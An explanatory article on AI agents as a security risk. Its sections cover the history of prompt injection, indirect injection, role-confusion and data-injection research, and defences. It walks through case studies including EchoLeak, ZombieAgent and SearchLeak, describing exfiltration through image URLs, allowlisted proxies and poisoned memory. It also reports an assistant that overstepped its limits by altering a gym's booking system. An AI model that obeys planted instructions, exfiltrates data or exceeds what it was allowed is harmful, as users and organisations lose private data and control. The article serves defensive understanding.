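# AI agents as a security risk: data theft, unintended actions and the problem of attribution

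## What is an AI agent, and why is it a new place to attack?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can take actions as well as write text. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, takes in text and continues it one small piece (a "token") at a time. A tool is any program the model can call, for example to search the web, read email or run code. People use agents to handle correspondence, write software and fill in web forms, and give them access to mailboxes, files and accounts to do so.

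This access creates security problems that chatbots mostly did not have. Agents read text written by strangers, who can put instructions in it. Agents can also leak or destroy data by mistake, and intruders can use them as hacking tools. After a breach, investigators may struggle to work out whether an AI acted, which one it was and who was running it.

Official definitions agree on what makes up an agent. NIST, the US standards agency, describes an agent system in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding" software that equips the model with tools. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre issued jointly with agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, distinguishes agents from ordinary generative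 AI by their ability to plan and act without human intervention. With a chatbot, a person usually decides what to do with the output.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a user types "summarise today's email and reply to the urgent ones". The model cannot open a mailbox because it can only produce text, so the scaffolding software has to turn that text into actions. The software first assembles a context, which is all the text the model can see at one moment. The context starts with the developer's instructions (be polite, ask before deleting anything) and a description of each tool, followed by the user's request.

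The model continues this text by writing a tool call, a short formatted line requesting today's messages. The software recognises the format, fetches the messages with the user's credential (a password, key or token that gives access to a system) and pastes them into the context below the request. Then the model runs again on the longer text. It may write another call, to open an attachment, and the software pastes in that result too. After several rounds, the model has written a summary and two calls to the "send" tool, and the software sends two replies from the user's address.

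By now the context holds text from the developer, the user and everybody who wrote to the user that day. Only the developer and the user should be able to give the model instructions. But as the software developer Simon Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the model receives all the text as one continuous sequence of tokens and cannot reliably judge an instruction by where it came from. Developers can label other people's messages as data, but the labels are also tokens in that sequence.

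OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a hypothetical case much like this one. A stranger sends the user an email that instructs the agent to forward the user's tax documents to an outside address. When the user asks for a summary of unread mail, the agent reads the message with the rest and may obey it. OpenAI also describes an attack that its own automated program found while testing the agent in the company's Atlas browser. The program placed a message in a test inbox, and when the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. OpenAI then retrained the model against attacks of this type.

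In such a case, the mail server cannot detect anything wrong, because the order to send comes with a valid credential from software the user authorised. Security engineers have long called such software a "confused deputy", meaning a component with high privileges that somebody with low privileges tricks into acting for them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, whereas a language model is "inherently confusable". He therefore advises designers to work out the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools, and to treat that as the size of the risk.

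In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) reviewed 116 papers and argues that an agent's exposure to attack differs in kind from a chatbot's, not just in degree. A bare model takes one input and gives one output, so filters at both ends can, in principle, cover it. An agent can cause harm through a chain of steps that are each legitimate. For example, if a user allows an agent to read and send mail, an attacker can steal data by getting it to do one after the other. Some agents also keep notes between sessions. An instruction that enters those notes today may take effect weeks later in an unrelated task, which makes the damage hard to trace to its cause.

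### The discovery and naming of prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user. More than one person found it in 2022. Preamble reported the flaw privately to OpenAI on 3 May, according to the company's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). Ten days later a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, asked publicly whether a "prompt-injection attack" might work on services built on GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time. Willison (2025) credits that post with coining the term. The problem became more widely known in September, when Riley Goodside posted a series of examples. A day later, Willison independently gave them the same name in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). Preamble published its own account on 22 September. *Exploring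 Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022), written for the security firm NCC Group, gives the same order of events and attributes the May report to Jon Cefalu.

In Goodside's demonstrations, a developer's prompt asked GPT-3 to translate a passage, the passage contained an instruction to print something else, and GPT-3 printed it. This worked even when the prompt warned that the passage might contain tricks. Within days, members of the public got a Twitter bot, released by a recruitment start-up to answer posts about remote work, to recite its own instructions and to write a threat against the US president.

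All of these were direct prompt injections, in which the attacker is the person typing to the model. The damage was mostly limited to embarrassment, because the bot could do little except produce text and the attacker was mostly using it on his own account.

The more serious form appeared in February 2023, when Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described what they called indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. In this attack, someone other than the user places hostile text in material that the model will fetch during its work, such as a web page, an email or a document. They demonstrated it on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, on code-completion systems, and on test applications they had built on GPT-4. When Bing Chat was open in the browser's sidebar, text on a web page could steer the chatbot even if the text was invisible to the human reader. The paper also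 discussed assistants that read email, open personal data and send messages, which few people had in early 2023. It described how such an assistant could hand over its owner's data, and how a message could spread from mailbox to mailbox like a computer worm.

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) describes the user as the attacker in a direct injection and the victim in an indirect one. It adds that one poisoned page can reach every user whose application retrieves it, with no further effort from the attacker. The victim need not be an individual. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV so that the recruiter's screening software approves it.

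People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, which means getting past a model's safety training so that it produces something its maker forbade. Willison complains that developers who mix up the two tend to dismiss both, because they see a chatbot's disgraceful output as the vendor's embarrassment, not theirs. But an injected instruction may involve nothing forbidden. For example, it could make an email agent forward a document, which is an everyday task, to the wrong recipient.

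### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

The name comes from SQL injection, an attack on programs that use the language SQL to query databases. A carelessly written program builds its query by pasting whatever a visitor typed into a command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can then get the database to run it, which can copy or erase records. In both attacks, text that should have been treated as data is treated as an instruction.

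Parameterised queries prevent this in databases. The program sends the command with a placeholder for the visitor's text, and sends the text separately. The database treats that text as a value even if it looks like a command, so the protection does not depend on recognising an attack.

Willison at first hoped for the same fix, a model with separate slots for instructions and data. A reader, Niel Thiart, pointed out that OpenAI already offered a version of GPT-3 with two such slots, and that text in the data slot could still take over the model. Four days after his first post, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. By April 2023 he had added a note to the first post saying that separate slots looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the current type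 of model.

David C explains that a database engine handles commands and values differently, so engineers can enforce a boundary between them. A language model processes all its text the same way, by predicting the next token. Developers can train it to prioritize instructions over data, mark the data, or scan for suspicious passages, but each of these methods adds a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. He concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix of the kind SQL injection has. He also worries about timing, because developers are now putting language models into most applications. SQL injection dates from the 1990s and peaked around 2010, after databases had gone into many websites whose builders had not protected them, and it took a decade of breaches to improve the defaults.

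Brodt and colleagues think the comparison with SQL injection is also misleading because it understates what prompt injection can do. An attacker who uses SQL injection generally gets access to a database, but one who uses prompt injection can do whatever the application has permission to do, which in some agents includes running commands on the user's computer.

Models may be able to resist planted instructions. In July 2026, the firm Trajectory Labs tested three recent Claude models in the coding agent made by Anthropic, which also makes the models and commissioned the test. None of the 720 attempts succeeded. Willison reported the result with respect but asked for more independent confirmation, and he doubted that the agent could catch a malicious program whose installation looks like a routine step. The test also covers only the 72 scenarios that the testers tried, whereas a parameterised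 query prevents SQL injection by design.

### The lethal trifecta

If nobody can guarantee that a model will ignore a stranger's instructions, the next best defense is to limit the harm that following them can do. Under Willison's "lethal trifecta", a rule of thumb from June 2025, an agent is open to data theft when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate outward. The last permits exfiltration, which means moving private data to where an outsider can read it. The email agent gets all three from the mailbox alone. Old messages are private data, new ones contain text from strangers, and the send tool can pass data to outsiders.

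The rule implies that taking away any one element stops the theft. Three imagined agents put that to the test.

The first agent plans holidays. It can read any web page and write to hotels, but its account holds no stored mail, files or passwords. An attacker may well hijack it through a hotel's page. The attacker could then make it give a dishonest recommendation or send spam from its account, but could learn only the private details in the request, such as the travel dates and budget.

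A payroll agent can read every salary in a company and email the payslips, but it takes in only files that the payroll department wrote. Nobody outside the department can therefore give it instructions to steal the data. That protection is lost when someone in the department connects the expenses system, which has a free-text box for comments, or forwards a supplier's invoice, because the agent's context then includes text written by outsiders.

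The third agent reads its owner's whole mailbox and shows a summary on the screen. It cannot send anything, open a web page or load a picture. A hostile message can still distort the summary, for instance by leaving out a warning from the bank, but the data cannot leave. Willison considers the outward channel the easiest element to remove without making an agent much less useful, and he notes that vendors have usually fixed reported leaks by closing it. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, applies the same principle by restricting outgoing network requests. OpenAI acknowledges that planted text may still affect the accuracy of an answer. Finding every outward channel is difficult, because an agent that cannot send messages may still leak data through the web address of a link or an embedded image.

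The rule holds for theft in all three cases, but it does not cover damage. An agent that reads strangers' text and can delete files can do damage without an outward channel, and the resignation letter in OpenAI's demonstration involved no theft.

David C passes on a stricter principle, from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. This would prevent both the theft and the resignation in the email agent example. It would also prevent the agent from doing half of what the user asked. A stranger has no right to send mail from the user's account, so the agent could summarise the urgent messages but not answer them.

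### Four kinds of case

Reports of "AI breaches" mix together events with quite different causes. The table separates them.

| Kind of case | What happens | An example with email |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacked agent | An outsider steers a legitimate user's agent through what it reads | A stranger's message causes the agent to forward tax documents |
| Misused agent | An intruder directs an agent as a tool against someone else | A criminal sets an agent to search a stolen mailbox for passwords |
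| Agent fault | An agent leaks data or causes damage with no attacker involved | The agent sends a confidential reply to the wrong person |
| Ordinary break-in | An attacker uses a conventional flaw in a system that happens to contain AI | A thief guesses the password to the email service's database |

NIST makes similar distinctions in its notice. It treats hostile data and harm caused by an uncompromised model as separate risks. It also sets aside flaws that agents share with all other software, and asks respondents not to write about the misuse of agents for cyberattacks. Brodt and colleagues also exclude conventional software exploits from their category, even where the results look the same, because such attacks do not work through the model.

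The results can look much the same. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that in August 2026 an AI assistant altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the change. This incident on a real system was an agent fault, because the user had wanted the classes but had not approved the method. The gym could see only its own records, so it might easily have mistaken the incident for a customer breaking in.

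## Why do language models follow instructions hidden in what they read?

Language models infer who is speaking partly from how a passage sounds, and anyone who writes a web page or an email controls how it sounds. The software around the model labels each passage with its source. Models learn to use those labels during training, but there is no guarantee that they always will.

Each message in the context begins with a reserved marker, called a special token, and a word for the role: system, developer, user, assistant (the model's own output) or tool. An outsider cannot write a special token, because if somebody types the same characters into a web page, the software turns them into ordinary text tokens. Companies train their models to rank the roles. As Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) explain in *IH-Challenge*, OpenAI's models should put system instructions first, then the developer's,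 then the user's. A web page arrives as a tool result, which ranks last.

A model can reliably read the role labels by finding the last special token before a passage and looking at the role that follows it. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) with only two layers could do this. But models learn to tell roles apart from example conversations in which label and style almost always agree, with short requests coming from users and blocks of structured data from tools. A model that goes by style therefore does about as well in training as one that goes by the label, but it can mistake a web page written to sound like a user for a message from the user.

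### Role confusion

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured whether label or style determines the role a model assigns to a passage when the two disagree. To detect that role, the researchers built "role probes". A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from the numbers a network computes for each token. The researchers wrapped passages of ordinary web text in each of five role labels in turn and trained the probe to identify the label. Because the wording was the same under every label, the probe could learn only the label's effect on those numbers.

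Ye and colleagues then relabelled the users' messages in 200 real conversations as tool output. In four open models, with roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that set a model's size), the messages still registered as user text, with an average probability of 76% to 88% for "user" and never more than 20% for "tool". In one of these models, text in the style of a model's private reasoning registered as reasoning at 85% with the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% when the researchers labelled the whole conversation as user text. They call this role confusion.

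The researchers also tested whether role confusion affects what an agent does. In 1,000 attempts, an agent summarised a web page that contained a command to upload a private file. They placed the same command in 212 framings, some of which claimed that it came from the user. The attack succeeded in 2% of attempts where the command registered least as user text and in 70% where it registered most.

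That is a correlation, and a persuasive framing might raise both figures independently. A second experiment gives stronger evidence because it changed the style but kept the argument. The researchers planted text that imitated a model's own reasoning and argued for granting a harmful request. Across six OpenAI models, up to the original GPT-5, the attack succeeded about 60% of the time, while the same requests alone or with standard jailbreaks succeeded 0–4% of the time. When the researchers paraphrased the planted reasoning to remove its characteristic style, success fell from 61% to 10%. Absurd arguments did almost as well as plausible ones, so the argument's quality seems to have mattered little.

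Later work partly supports this account. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026), who work at a security vendor, adapted the measure for two newer open models. It scored 0.82 and 0.80 at distinguishing harmless text from successful attacks, but only 0.63 and 0.76 for failed ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. However, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) caution in *Readable Before Actionable* that a probe may identify a role correctly without detecting the signal that determines the model's next action.

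A model may also follow injected instructions even when its internal states encode that an injection is present. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on eight open models to predict whether the latest tool result contained an injection. The probes scored 0.93–0.98 on unfamiliar attacks, even though the agents often followed the injected instructions, a mismatch the paper calls a knowledge–action gap. These scores should be read with caution because simple statistics about the conversation, mostly the position of a message, can score 0.91–0.98 in the standard evaluation, according to *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026).

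The models' written reasoning is better evidence of the gap. Gupta and Tembey cite 634 turns from Dong's study in which a small Qwen model encountered an injection and the probe flagged it. In 47% of those turns, the model's reasoning explicitly identified the risk, but the model still took no defensive action. Confusion about who is speaking cannot fully explain those cases.

### Requests that look like part of the job

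Planted text can also succeed by looking like a detail of the user's task. Rahman and Kim (2026) tested this in *The Framing Gap*. They asked an agent to summarise a web page and gave it a made-up secret and a policy that forbade sending the secret anywhere except one trusted address. The agent's tools only recorded what it tried to do, so nothing could leak. They counted an attack as successful if the agent kept the secret when reading a clean page but tried to give it away when reading the poisoned one.

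The researchers first tried ten kinds of overt attack, including direct orders, hidden text and appeals to urgency. They then wrote pages that never asked the agent to disclose a secret. Some presented the secret as a required part of a routine step, and others made the attacker's address look like the trusted one.

| Model | Overt attacks that succeeded | Reframed attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
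| GPT-4o | 0% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.0% | 62.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 10.0% | 62.5% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 19.5% | 62.5% |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 22.0% | 86.2% |
| Mistral (7B) | 26.0% | 27.5% |

None of the 200 overt attacks worked on GPT-4o. Two of the reframed pages worked on it every time, and others never did. The 40% is an average over eight pages, including a plain baseline.

Rahman and Kim tested whether reframed attacks work by talking the model out of a duty to keep the secret. In an ablation, they deleted the confidentiality policy and ran both the overt and the reframed attacks on GPT-4o again. Overt attacks still failed every time. Reframed attacks succeeded in 38.1% of trials without the policy and 31.9% with it, a difference well within the noise, so the policy was doing little to protect the secret. (The 31.9% comes from a fresh run of the same set-up that had earlier given 40%.)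 They conclude that GPT-4o carried out the reframed request because it read as part of the task.

GPT-4o ignored the overt attacks even when no policy protected the secret, apparently because of how the requests looked. In a related test, attacks failed when the page called the secret a credential, but sometimes succeeded when an otherwise similar page used a different name for it. These results fit the distinction Ye and colleagues draw between role perception, in which a model disregards a command because it came from a web page, and attack memorisation, in which the model recognises a familiar kind of attack. Memorisation gives little protection against unfamiliar wording.

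Policies can still make a difference. When Rahman and Kim rewrote theirs to list the forbidden behaviours and ban passing on the secret "in any form", the reframed attacks failed in all 120 trials. When the policy had the list but not that phrase, 48.8% of the attacks succeeded. The attacks could also be detected. GPT-4o mini, asked only to look for instructions to pass on a secret, flagged all 80 reframed pages and no clean ones. A general-purpose detector might do worse, since it wouldn't be told what to look for.

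These percentages are a poor guide to the risk in a real product. GPT-4o was the strongest model in the study and is old by the standards of late 2026. Each agent took a single step, and the secret had no legitimate use in the task. Results also depended heavily on wording. Five paraphrases of one successful trick had success rates ranging from 0% to 100%, and thirteen newly written pages failed in all 130 trials. When the researchers tried four of their pages on the ChatGPT product, it did not reveal the secret in any of 48 trials. They could not tell whether this was due to a different model, a filter or something else. The study shows that a model can resist every overt request and still comply when the same request looks routine, but it does not measure how often this happens in real use.

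### False data without an instruction

An attacker may not need to plant any instruction. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that pass off a stranger's text as trustworthy data. When an agent fetches an email, the mail tool returns a record with several fields. The mail service supplies the sender's address, which the agent needs to rely on, but the stranger who wrote the email controls the body. The stranger can imitate the record's layout in the body, so that the model mistakes one email for two, the second apparently from the user's colleague. If the user has asked the agent to act on that colleague's messages, it acts on the forged one.

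SQL injection works only if the attacker uses the exact punctuation that the database recognises, so developers can block it by altering those characters. Language models, however, can also process punctuation that is only approximately right. When Choi and colleagues replaced the punctuation of JSON, a common format for structured data, with other marks, GPT-5.2 still accepted the false data in 36–43% of cases.

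The researchers tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 157 cases. The questions were simple, such as who wrote the first comment. The models returned the attacker's data in 31.3–43.3% of the JSON cases and 33.3–100% of the web-page cases. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini failed every web-page case, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro failed a third. In JSON, a complete imitation of a record worked far more often than stray fields, which worked in 12–20% of cases. This suggests that the models misread the structure of the data rather than accepting any claim they came across.

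The researchers then compared false data with planted instructions on a GPT-5.2 agent in AgentDojo, a public set of simulated tasks in email, banking, travel and other settings. With no added defences, 0.2% of 935 planted-instruction attacks succeeded, compared with 49.1% of 108 false-data attacks. The gap may be partly because the instruction attacks came with a benchmark published in 2024, so OpenAI could have trained its model against them, whereas the researchers had just devised the data attacks.

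The researchers also demonstrated data injection on real products, with no known victims. A crafted product review could make a web agent click a "buy" button when it was trying to open more reviews. This attack worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source agent Nanobrowser, but failed on ChatGPT Atlas, which gives the parts of a page random labels that an attacker cannot predict. Other versions of the attack worked on the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google acknowledged the reports.

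### Can training cure it, or is the architecture at fault?

The case for training is that the labels are sound and a simple rule can read them, so a model could presumably learn to rely on them. Guo and colleagues at OpenAI retrained GPT-5 Mini on conflicts between high-ranking and low-ranking instructions while another model kept inventing new attacks. Paid human attackers, who could refine their attempts, beat the original model on 36.2% of tasks and the retrained one on 11.7%, even though they made more attempts per task against the retrained one. The retrained model also resisted 100% of an internal set of agent injections, up from 44% before. The improvement carried over to kinds of attack that were not in the training data.

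But the human attackers attempted only simple text tasks, such as getting the model to reveal a PIN, and the internal set of injections was fixed in advance. When Guo and colleagues trained an automated attacker against the finished model, the attacker's success rate gradually rose.

Dong and colleagues give another reason to look at training. Their probe found a signal of injections inside two Qwen models even before the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. If that signal is genuine, the models can detect an attack but don't reliably use that information to resist it. In a difficult AgentDojo setting, inserting a short prompt to reason about injections whenever the probe raised an alarm cut the rate of successful attacks on one model from 34.6% to zero.

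So far, however, training against one kind of attack has often left models open to others. Edelman and colleagues tested recent models with planted text that combined a user's style with imitations of the special tokens. Claude Opus 5 carried out malicious requests 29.7% of the time when they came from a tool result and 28.6% of the time when they came from a real user. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 47.8% and 49.8%. The forged requests therefore worked about as well as real ones. The researchers let the planted text through unaltered, whereas a real tool might strip out the imitations, which may partly explain why the attack did so much better than Trajectory Labs's 720 failed attempts on Claude.

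They then retrained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to resist one kind of imitation at a time. Training against false markers gave no protection against misleading style. Training against misleading style helped slightly with a few false markers, but not with those in Qwen's own format. A possible explanation comes from a small network trained from scratch, which began to rely on anything that looked like a marker, real or false, as it learned to ignore style. Rahman and Kim found a similar limit in SecAlign, a published training-based defence. It stopped a standard injection in all 20 trials, but 32.5% of the reframed attacks succeeded.

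On the other side, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), three independent researchers, try to turn David C's doubts about training into a proof in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. A model converts each token into a list of numbers, and a word gets the same initial list whether it comes from the developer or a stranger. Suppose that an ideal observer has to tell from the model's internal numbers whether a piece of text is trusted, and that trusted and untrusted text are equally common. The observer's lowest possible error rate is

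error = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two kinds of text are. It is 0 if their numbers follow the same distribution and 1 if the distributions never overlap. At a TV of 0.98, the observer is wrong 1% of the time, and only a TV of 1 allows perfect separation. Pant and colleagues add that finite training cannot guarantee correct behaviour for the unlimited number of ways to encode the same message. They conclude that a model of this design can never guarantee perfect protection.

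The argument depends on whether the numbers representing trusted and untrusted text must overlap. The initial numbers plainly do. But a transformer then updates each token's numbers using the tokens before it, including the special tokens that an outsider cannot forge. Pant and colleagues assume that the updated numbers also overlap, but the overlap might not exist in a model that had learned the simple rule Edelman and colleagues describe. The proof is therefore a good reason to distrust guarantees based on training alone, but it does not show that training must fail in practice. It also does not apply to designs that process trusted and untrusted text separately or leave decisions about tools to a program outside the model.

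*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) tests a change to the model's architecture. The software applies a fixed rotation to the numbers that initially represent each token it classes as data, so the model receives the same word in a different form depending on where it came from. An attacker cannot undo this by writing different text. In models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and no special safety training, the average success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of injections and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. The attacks that still succeeded suggest that marking data in a way attackers cannot forge is not enough, because the model must also learn to act on the mark.

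Ye and colleagues call role confusion a structural flaw, but their experiments, like those of Rahman and Kim, show what particular models had learned and do not rule out that a model of the same design could learn to do better. The experiments support the narrower claim that resistance to familiar attacks is weak evidence of resistance to new ones.

Data injection makes the problem harder because most proposed remedies, whether in training or architecture, try to separate instructions from data. In the forged email, the real sender's address and the false one are both data and arrive in the same tool result, so a model that never mistook data for an instruction could still take the false address for the real one.

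## How can an agent be made to give away private data?

In January 2025, researchers at the start-up Aim Security found that a single email could extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Excel, Outlook, PowerPoint and Teams. They named the flaw EchoLeak. The attack was a demonstration, and no victims are known. Microsoft confirmed the flaw, which is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

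### EchoLeak

The attacker in Aim's demonstration needed only the email address of an employee at the target company. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of the flaw, explains that the planted instructions read like ordinary business correspondence addressed to the employee. Microsoft's classifier, which checked incoming text for prompt injections, missed them.

When an employee asks Copilot about a project, it searches the mail and files that the employee can open and adds relevant passages to its context. These can include text from a stranger's email alongside confidential documents. How much data an attacker could steal therefore depended on how much the employee had permission to read. Cybersecurity Dive lists chat histories, Teams conversations and documents in OneDrive and SharePoint, Microsoft's file-storage services, among the data that could be exposed.

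Copilot could not send email on its own, so the attack used Copilot's answer to carry the data out. Copilot can include an image in an answer by writing its web address, which the employee's program then loads. If the address contains private data, whoever runs the server can read it. Microsoft had tried to prevent this by removing outside links from Copilot's answers and allowing images only from approved sites. Aim got past the link filter and found that a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list would pass the image request on to an outside server.

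Aim called EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack because the victim did not have to click on anything. Accounts differ on whether the victim had to do anything else. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Fortune that Copilot scans a user's emails in the background (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). Reddy and Gujral write that the victim first has to ask Copilot a question that causes it to retrieve the email. Either way, the victim does nothing unusual. The planted text also kept Copilot from mentioning the email in its answer, so the only visible sign might have been an image that failed to load.

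Willison (2025) described EchoLeak as an extended version of thefts that researchers had already shown in a dozen products, and as another case of the lethal trifecta. It mattered more than most of those thefts because it needed no click and because so many companies had adopted Copilot. More than 10,000 businesses were using it by mid-2024, according to Reddy and Gujral.

### What Microsoft fixed, and whether anyone lost data

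Aim reported EchoLeak to Microsoft soon after finding it. Microsoft tried to fix it in April 2025, found more problems in May and finished the repair that month on its own servers, so customers did not have to install anything. Aim and Microsoft made the flaw public on 11 June. Gruss told Goldman that five months was very long for such a repair, and that it took that long partly because Microsoft had to find the right teams and explain a new kind of flaw to them.

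Microsoft has said little about the fix. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips embedded images and some kinds of link from outside material, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of external communications. These changes block particular routes of attack but do not stop a model from following instructions in an email.

Microsoft describes the flaw in one sentence, reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), as "command injection" in Copilot that allows an unauthorised attacker to disclose information over a network. Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5. Both judged that an attack would be easy, would need no action by the user and could expose highly confidential data. Only Microsoft judged that an attacker could also alter some data and affect systems beyond the faulty component.

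Neither score measures whether anyone exploited the flaw. Three days after publication, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, assessed this and recorded no exploitation. Microsoft told Fortune that its customers were unaffected, and SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that the company's disclosure said nobody had exploited the flaw. Gruss told Cybersecurity Dive that Copilot's default settings had left most organisations open to attack, but that there was no evidence that any customer had been targeted.

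Gruss's statement is somewhat credible because a real victim would have made Aim's discovery more newsworthy. The lack of customer complaints is weaker evidence, since a victim would probably have noticed nothing. Microsoft was better placed to look for victims because it ran both Copilot and the Teams service through which the data would have left, but it did not say what it had checked in its statement to reporters.

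### Later disclosures

Researchers have since found ways to take data from several other assistants. The table lists the main cases up to August 2026, all of them demonstrations.

| Product and date of disclosure | Way in | Data at risk | What the user had to do | Maker's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak), June 2025 | An email | Mail, files and chats | Use Copilot normally | Fixed in May 2025 |
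| ChatGPT with connected services (ZombieAgent), January 2026 | An email, document or web page | Connected mail, files and code | Use ChatGPT normally | Fixed in December 2025 |
| Microsoft Copilot Studio, April 2026 | A SharePoint form | Customer data | Nothing | Patched in January 2026, though the finder says data could still leak |
| Salesforce Agentforce, April 2026 | A public enquiry form | Sales leads | Unclear | Fixed the reported case and required approval for emails |
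| Microsoft 365 Copilot (SearchLeak), June 2026 | A link to a real Microsoft site | Mail, calendar and files | Click once | Fixed by the time of disclosure |
| Claude for Chrome, July 2026 | A fake click from another browser extension | Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar | Have the extension installed and, by default, approve the task | Still open in the 7 July release |
| Copilot Personal (CoSnitch), August 2026 | A link | Chats and connected Gmail, Drive and Calendar | Click once | Fixed in August 2026 |

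ZombieAgent is the attack most similar to EchoLeak. In January, the security company Radware (2026) announced that hidden instructions in an email, document or web page could take over ChatGPT when it read them, for example while summarising an inbox. The risk had grown because OpenAI now let users connect ChatGPT to other services. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* lists Gmail, Outlook, Google Drive and GitHub, where programmers store code.

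EchoLeak worked through a single answer, but Radware's researchers showed that ZombieAgent could also persist by using planted text to add rules to ChatGPT's long-term memory. They also described a version that could spread by email to the victim's contacts. Greshake and colleagues had described this kind of computer worm in 2023, and Radware's version would run on a widely used product.

A company would also find this kind of attack hard to detect. ChatGPT reads the mail and sends the data from OpenAI's servers, so nothing passes through the employee's computer or the company's network. Radware points out that the company's usual security tools would therefore record nothing. The only relevant logs would be OpenAI's and any kept by the connected services.

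Companies can build their own agents with Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce. The security firm Capsule Security found that an outsider could attack such agents by filling in a form. In the Agentforce case, according to Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026), this was a website form for enquiries from possible customers, in which anyone could write anything without logging in. The agent could treat instructions in the form as legitimate and email out the details of other sales leads. In Copilot Studio, a SharePoint form could similarly cause an agent to email customer data to an attacker.

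A form like this exists to receive text from strangers, so a company cannot protect itself by blocking unknown senders. The channel for sending data out was email, which sales agents normally use to answer enquiries, so a message to an unfamiliar address would look like another reply.

### Requests that seem to come from the user

In EchoLeak, ZombieAgent and the form attacks, the model treated a stranger's text as an instruction. In SearchLeak, CoSnitch and the Claude for Chrome attack, the software around the model mistook someone else's request for the user's.

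The security firm Varonis found a flaw, called SearchLeak, in the part of Microsoft 365 Copilot that searches a company's data. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* explains that a link to the search page could contain a question, which Copilot ran as soon as the victim clicked. An attacker's question could make Copilot search the victim's mailbox and put what it found into the address of an image. When Bing, Microsoft's search engine, requested that image, the data went to the attacker. Copilot could read anything the victim could, including one-time login codes and password-reset links, which may stay valid for several minutes.

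The link led to a real Microsoft address, so a careful employee would have had little reason to distrust it, and a filter that blocks suspicious sites would probably have let it through. Better training against prompt injection might not have helped either, because the attacker's text arrived in the place meant for the user's question. Even a model that had learned to rank its sources perfectly would have given that text the user's authority.

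CoSnitch, also from Varonis, used the same sort of link against Copilot Personal, the version for private individuals. At first it exposed only what the victim had told Copilot. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* reports that it could also reach Gmail, Google Drive and the calendar if the victim had connected those accounts. Separately, a web page that the victim asked Copilot to summarise could plant instructions in Copilot's memory. UNU, the United Nations University, notes that these would survive a change of password or device and remain until the user cleared Copilot's memory.

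An attacker could misuse Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, without giving it any hostile text. The agent offers nine built-in tasks, some of which read the user's Gmail, calendar or latest Google Doc. Each starts when the user clicks a button at claude.ai. Manifold Security, a security firm, found that the software did not check whether a person had made the click, so another browser extension could fake one. Because Anthropic had written the task, the model had no attacker's instruction to recognise.

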